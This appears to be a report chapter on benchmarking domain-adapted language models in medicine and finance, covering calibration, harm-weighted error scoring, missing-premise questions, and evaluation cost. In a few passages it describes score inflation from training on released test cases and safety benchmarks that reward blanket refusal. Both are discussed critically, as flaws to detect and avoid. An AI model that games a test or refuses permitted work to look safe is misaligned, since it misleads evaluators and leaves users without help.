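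Fine-tuning can harm calibration outside the field too. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models for their confidence on TruthfulQA and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points, compared with 9.1 points for a method that adjusts the size of the training steps to the model's error.

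A financial model can be well calibrated without being useful. The small models in *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance* (2026) learned to predict market movements from noisy past returns and showed little overconfidence. One had a calibration error of 0.026 overall and 0.050 on one type of question. But none of the models predicted the direction of the market better than the historical frequency of rises. If a share rises on 52% of days, a model that always gives a 52% chance of a rise is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a trader.

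Developers can correct much of the calibration error after training by fitting a simple curve that converts the model's stated confidence into a realistic one. This requires at least a few hundred questions with known answers, kept separate from the test. On medical image questions, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reduced the average calibration error of models with 7 to 8 billion weights from 0.243 to between 0.03 and 0.04.

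Such a curve can't make confidence more informative, because it leaves the answers ranked in essentially the same order. The medical LLaVA gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Rescaling might make its confidence match its average accuracy without helping to choose which answers a doctor should check. Ma and colleagues instead train models to improve the ranking. On a cybersecurity test, 4 of their model's 25 most confident answers were still wrong, and they report no equivalent test for finance or medicine.

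## What should a benchmark for an adapted model contain?

A benchmark for an adapted model is better designed as a grid, in which each cell is one model taking one kind of test under one prompting strategy. A developer who tests only exam accuracy will miss most of the side effects of adaptation, such as lost reasoning ability and overconfidence.

### The grid

The benchmark should compare the adapted model with its base model, to measure the effect of the training, and with a current general model of similar size, which a buyer could run instead.

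Each model answers with a direct prompt and with chain of thought, since adaptation can help with one and hurt with the other. The tester uses validation questions to choose the prompt layout separately for each model. Worked examples are necessary only if one of the models has had no instruction training, and retrieval only if the finished product will use it.

| Kind of test | Medical example | Financial example | Reason to include it |
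|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | New questions in the style of MedQA | New questions in the style of the CFA exams | Cheap to mark and easy to compare with older results |
| Real records or filings | Choosing drugs from a hospital record | Calculating ratios from filings newer than the training data | Closest to the work a buyer wants done |
| Outside the field | General knowledge, mathematics, following a format | The same | Shows what the model has forgotten |
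| Behaviour | Refusals, calibration, missing information, reasoning | The same | Failures here can do harm however much the model knows |

The chain-decoupling rate is a candidate for the reasoning test if clinicians first confirm that each edit should change the answer. All the models answer the same questions so that the tester can run paired tests. One judge model marks all the free text because judges differ in strictness. The tester names the main comparison in advance so that nobody can pick a flattering result from the grid afterwards.

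A benchmark should keep some of its questions private. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) released 30% of the cases in their medical benchmark, NOHARM, and kept the rest private. To see how training on the test would affect scores, they fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B on the released cases. It scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones, so a much higher score on the released cases is a sign that a model has trained on them.

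### What exam accuracy leaves out

Exam accuracy doesn't measure whether the model would omit an urgent test, lose track of information in a long record or write a usable letter. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) cites a review in which only 5% of healthcare evaluations used real patient records, while 64% focused on licensing exams and diagnosis.

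*Large Language Models in the Clinic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 older models on both exam questions and open-ended tasks. Llama 3 70B scored 78.8% on MedQA, but its F1 was only 10.2 out of 100 when it had to list suitable drugs for a patient with no options to choose from. The two scores are on different scales, and the answer key came from doctors' recommendations in online consultations, so some of the drugs marked wrong may have been reasonable.

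The gain from adaptation also depends on the task. Clinical-Camel scored 0.6 points higher than its base model, Llama 2 70B, on MedQA and 2.9 points higher on the drug lists (8.4 against 5.5), but slightly lower on summaries of hospital stays.

Accuracy also doesn't show how severe the errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded the errors of 21 open-weight models for severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five points of each other but clearly different shares of severe errors.

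### Scoring errors by the harm they do

A simple harm score gives each error a weight according to its severity:

harm per 100 cases = 100 × (w₁ × mild errors + w₂ × moderate errors + w₃ × severe errors) / number of cases

NOHARM takes its cases from real questions that doctors sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error, and so is leaving out one rated 7 or higher. The further the rating is from 5, the more severe the error. NOHARM weights errors by severity, at 1, 8 or 24, in an F1 score that also rewards good recommendations.

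In this invented medical example, two models each handle 100 cases and make at most one error per case:

| | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 76 |
| Mild errors | 20 | 12 |
| Moderate errors | 9 | 8 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 4 |
| Harm per 100 cases | 116 | 172 |

The adapted model is more accurate and does about 48% more harm. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because small changes to them kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't measure how many mild injuries equal a severe one. A developer should therefore publish the error counts and try other weights. In this example, with the other two weights fixed, the adapted model does more harm whenever a severe error counts for more than 5.3 mild ones.

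Severe errors are rare, so a benchmark needs many cases to measure them. If one model makes four severe errors and another makes one, the difference could still be luck. A model that makes none in 100 cases could have a true rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would make none in 100 cases about 5% of the time.

In finance, errors can be weighted by how much money they cost. Suppose, in another invented example, that a bank uses a model to copy one figure from each of 1,000 filings. The base model makes 50 rounding errors, each costing $20 of staff time, or $1,000 in total. The adapted model makes only 19 rounding errors, but it also enters one figure in millions instead of thousands. That error reaches a regulatory report and costs $25,000 to correct. The adapted model raises accuracy from 95% to 98%, but it also raises the average cost of errors from $1 to about $25 per filing.

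Testers should count errors of omission separately, because multiple-choice exams can't reveal them. In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice on separate scales, and weights cases by urgency. Adaptation can reduce one kind of harm while increasing the other, since a model may leave more out if it learns to answer briefly and make more mistakes if it learns to write at length.

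### When the right reply is a question

Most benchmarks give credit only for answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing when a vital fact is missing. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,020 financial exam questions in English and Chinese, 842 of which had an essential premise removed. One original question gives the expected fall in a bond's yield as 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The edited version omits that figure and asks how large the fall will be, with options of 10, 20, 25 and 30. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and gave its confidence as 85 out of 100.

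Accuracy on the edited questions is misleading because Dai and colleagues kept the old answer key, so a model gets credit if its guess matches an answer that the question no longer supports. The five general models scored 8 to 13 points higher on the edited English questions than on the originals. Having less information can't have improved their reasoning, so the edited set may contain easier questions.

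Dai and colleagues also replaced the old answer with "none of the above" and checked whether the model's explanation named the missing premise. These are the percentages for English questions:

| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Named what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 89.1 | 20.7 |
| DianJin-R1 32B (financial) | 88.3 | 29.2 |
| XuanYuan3 70B (financial) | 84.7 | 8.4 |
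| Fin-R1 7B (financial) | 84.5 | 42.5 |

The second column is the one to report, because "none of the above" was correct every time. The first column may also have a scoring problem, because gpt-oss-120b scored exactly the same, 89.10%, on the version with the old answer key. Fin-R1 is clearly the best at naming the missing premise, but the study didn't include its base model, so its financial training may not be the reason.

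Safety benchmarks can easily reward a model for refusing everything. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests whether models wrongly approve cancer treatments, combines six measures into a safety score out of 100. Five of them, worth 80 points, reward a model for withholding approval, so a model that never approves any treatment scores at least 80.

Scoring questions in pairs avoids both problems:

pair score = pairs in which the model answers the complete question correctly and names what is missing from the incomplete one / all pairs

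A model that always answers or always declines scores zero if credit requires handling both questions in a pair correctly. The MedQA question about the pregnant woman would pair well with a version that omits the statement that she has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. Without that statement, she might have a kidney infection, for which nitrofurantoin is the wrong drug, so the model should ask about those signs before it chooses.

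### Reporting by skill

Two models with the same score can be good at different things. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, try to show this with FinCDM, a method that borrows from educational testing:

1. Finance experts write three questions on each of 70 concepts from the Chinese accountancy exam, such as leases or long-term investment decisions.
2. One table, X, records which models answered which questions correctly. Another, Q, records which concepts each question tests.
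3. An algorithm looks for a small set of hidden skills that explains both tables, so that X ≈ EU and Q ≈ EV. E links questions to skills, U links skills to models, and V links skills to concepts.
4. Multiplying U and V gives each model a mastery score for each concept. A score above 0.9 counts as mastery.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro both answered 84% of the questions correctly. Gemini was stronger on leases, and Doubao on investment and financing decisions. A bank that wanted help with lease accounting could not tell from the overall scores which model to choose.

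GLM-4 mastered the most concepts, 40 of 70 against Doubao's 34, although it answered only 63% of the questions correctly. Its correct answers may be concentrated in fewer concepts, but three questions per concept is too few to be sure. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would get all three right on about 15 of the 70 concepts by luck. Kuang and colleagues also cut replies off at 64 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

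For a matched pair, a handful of broad skills with at least 100 questions each is more realistic. Even then, at the rate of disagreement in Buskila's study, only gains of about 15 points or more would be reliably detectable, so the skill scores mainly help decide what to test next. Labelling questions by concept can reveal gaps in coverage before any model is run. Kuang and colleagues labelled 101 accounting questions from an existing benchmark, FinEval, and found that they covered only 38 of the 70 concepts.

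### One set of results, three headlines

The following results are invented. A developer adapts an 8-billion-parameter model to medicine and compares it with its base model and with a newer general model of the same size. Each test has 1,000 questions, and the adapted and base models disagree on a quarter of them.

Three people write about the results. The developer announces that medical training cuts exam errors by 25%, because accuracy with the direct prompt rose from 60% to 70%. A sceptical doctor writes that medical training does nothing for work on patient records, because the difference there is a statistical tie. A rival company writes that an ordinary model beats the medical one, because the newer model scores 75% on the exam and the adapted one 71% when both reason first. Each statement has a number behind it. This table would have made all three harder to write:

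| Test | Base model | Adapted model | Gain (95% interval) | Newer general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, direct prompt | 60 | 70 | +10 (+7 to +13) | 69 |
| Exam, chain of thought | 67 | 71 | +4 (+1 to +7) | 75 |
| Patient records, chain of thought | 50 | 47 | −3 (−6 to 0) | 55 |
| Outside medicine, chain of thought | 64 | 59 | −5 (−8 to −2) | 70 |
| Missing-information pairs, chain of thought | 40 | 28 | −12 (−15 to −9) | 42 |

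More than half of the 10-point exam gain disappears when the base model can reason. The training's largest effect, which nobody mentioned, was to make the adapted model much worse at noticing missing information.

### What existing frameworks cover

MedHELM is the strongest benchmark for everyday medical work. Its 37 sets of questions, 14 of them private, cover 121 tasks, from writing notes to billing, that 29 clinicians helped define. It uses one standard prompt for every model, and it tested MedGemma 4B without also testing its base model, Gemma 3 4B. The project is still active, and Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM EHRSQL* lists 13 models from release 4.0.0 on a test of writing database queries.

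*BRIDGE* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, comes closest to the grid in its choice of models and prompts. It has 87 tasks on real clinical text in nine languages, with separate rankings for direct prompts, chain-of-thought prompts and prompts with five worked examples. By April 2026 it included 107 models, some of which form matched pairs of an adapted model and its base. HuatuoGPT-o1 72B averages 41.0 and its base, Qwen2.5 72B, averages 41.6. Gemma 4 31B, a newer general model less than half their size, averages 46.7.

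The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, launched on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, ranks models mainly by accuracy on exam questions. The Open FinLLM Leaderboard covers a wider range of tasks, including extraction, risk management and forecasting. When Rao and colleagues entered it in 2025, they could upload a model but not change the prompt or the way the organisers read its answers. They report that DeepSeek models lost points because their replies included reasoning.

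| Framework | Kinds of test | Prompting | Base model beside the adapted one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM | Exams and real clinical work | One standard prompt | Not for MedGemma 4B |
| BRIDGE | Real clinical text | Direct, chain of thought, five examples | For some models |
| Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard | Mostly exams | One standard format | Only if somebody submits both |
| Open FinLLM Leaderboard (2025) | Financial text, calculation, forecasting | One fixed prompt per task | Only if somebody submits both |

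A developer who uses any of these still has to add tests outside the field and most of the tests of behaviour.

### What a small team can afford

Three models, two prompting strategies and four kinds of test make 24 runs. With 1,500 questions each for exams and records and 1,000 each for the other two tests, the models produce 30,000 replies. Trying 11 layouts with each model and strategy on two of the tests, using 200 validation questions per test, adds 26,400 replies. If a judge model marks every reply on records and behaviour, that adds 15,000 calls and brings the total to 71,400.

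The models being tested need a manageable amount of computing, about four hours if a chain-of-thought reply takes 1,000 tokens and one graphics card produces 2,000 tokens a second. Judge models can cost far more. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimated that testing GPT-4o mini on an earlier version of the benchmark, with 35 sets of questions, cost up to $39 for its answers and $766 for the three judge models that marked them.

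The first cut should be to the number of layouts, because trying four instead of 11 saves 16,800 replies and chain of thought makes models less sensitive to layout anyway. Next, the newer general model can run with chain of thought only, which saves another 9,100 replies and leaves 45,500. Cutting questions is a worse option, because halving the 1,500 exam questions would raise the smallest detectable gain from about 3.9 points to 5.6. The base model and the tests on real records should be cut last.

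The stronger objection to such a grid is that it takes too much expert time. For NOHARM, physicians made 12,747 ratings for 100 cases, which would take about 70 hours at 20 seconds per rating. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using juries of language models to rate harm instead. But experts have to rate the actions only once. NOHARM's judge model then uses those ratings to score any new model, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). Small teams can reuse the released cases, and several hospitals could share the work of writing new ones.

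### Would only a trial settle it?

Wu and colleagues provide good evidence for the objection that no benchmark can show whether a model helps doctors or bankers do their jobs. They asked 101 physicians to write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average and left out many of its good suggestions. They scored lower than many AI systems did alone. An adapted model's gain of a few points over its base could easily disappear in that kind of use.

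A trial is therefore necessary before anyone claims that a model improves care, and even this one scored written plans, not patient outcomes. But a trial is a poor way to measure what adaptation added. This one produced only 202 plans per condition, probably too few to detect a difference of a few points between two similar models, and a developer can't run a trial for every new version. The grid can measure that difference in days and help a hospital choose which model to test in a trial.

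A trial also needs to compare the model with a realistic alternative. In NOHARM, doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst model. Where patients wait months for a specialist, an imperfect model may therefore still be an improvement. Banks can test a model more cheaply by running it on live filings for a few months while staff do the work as usual, then comparing the results.
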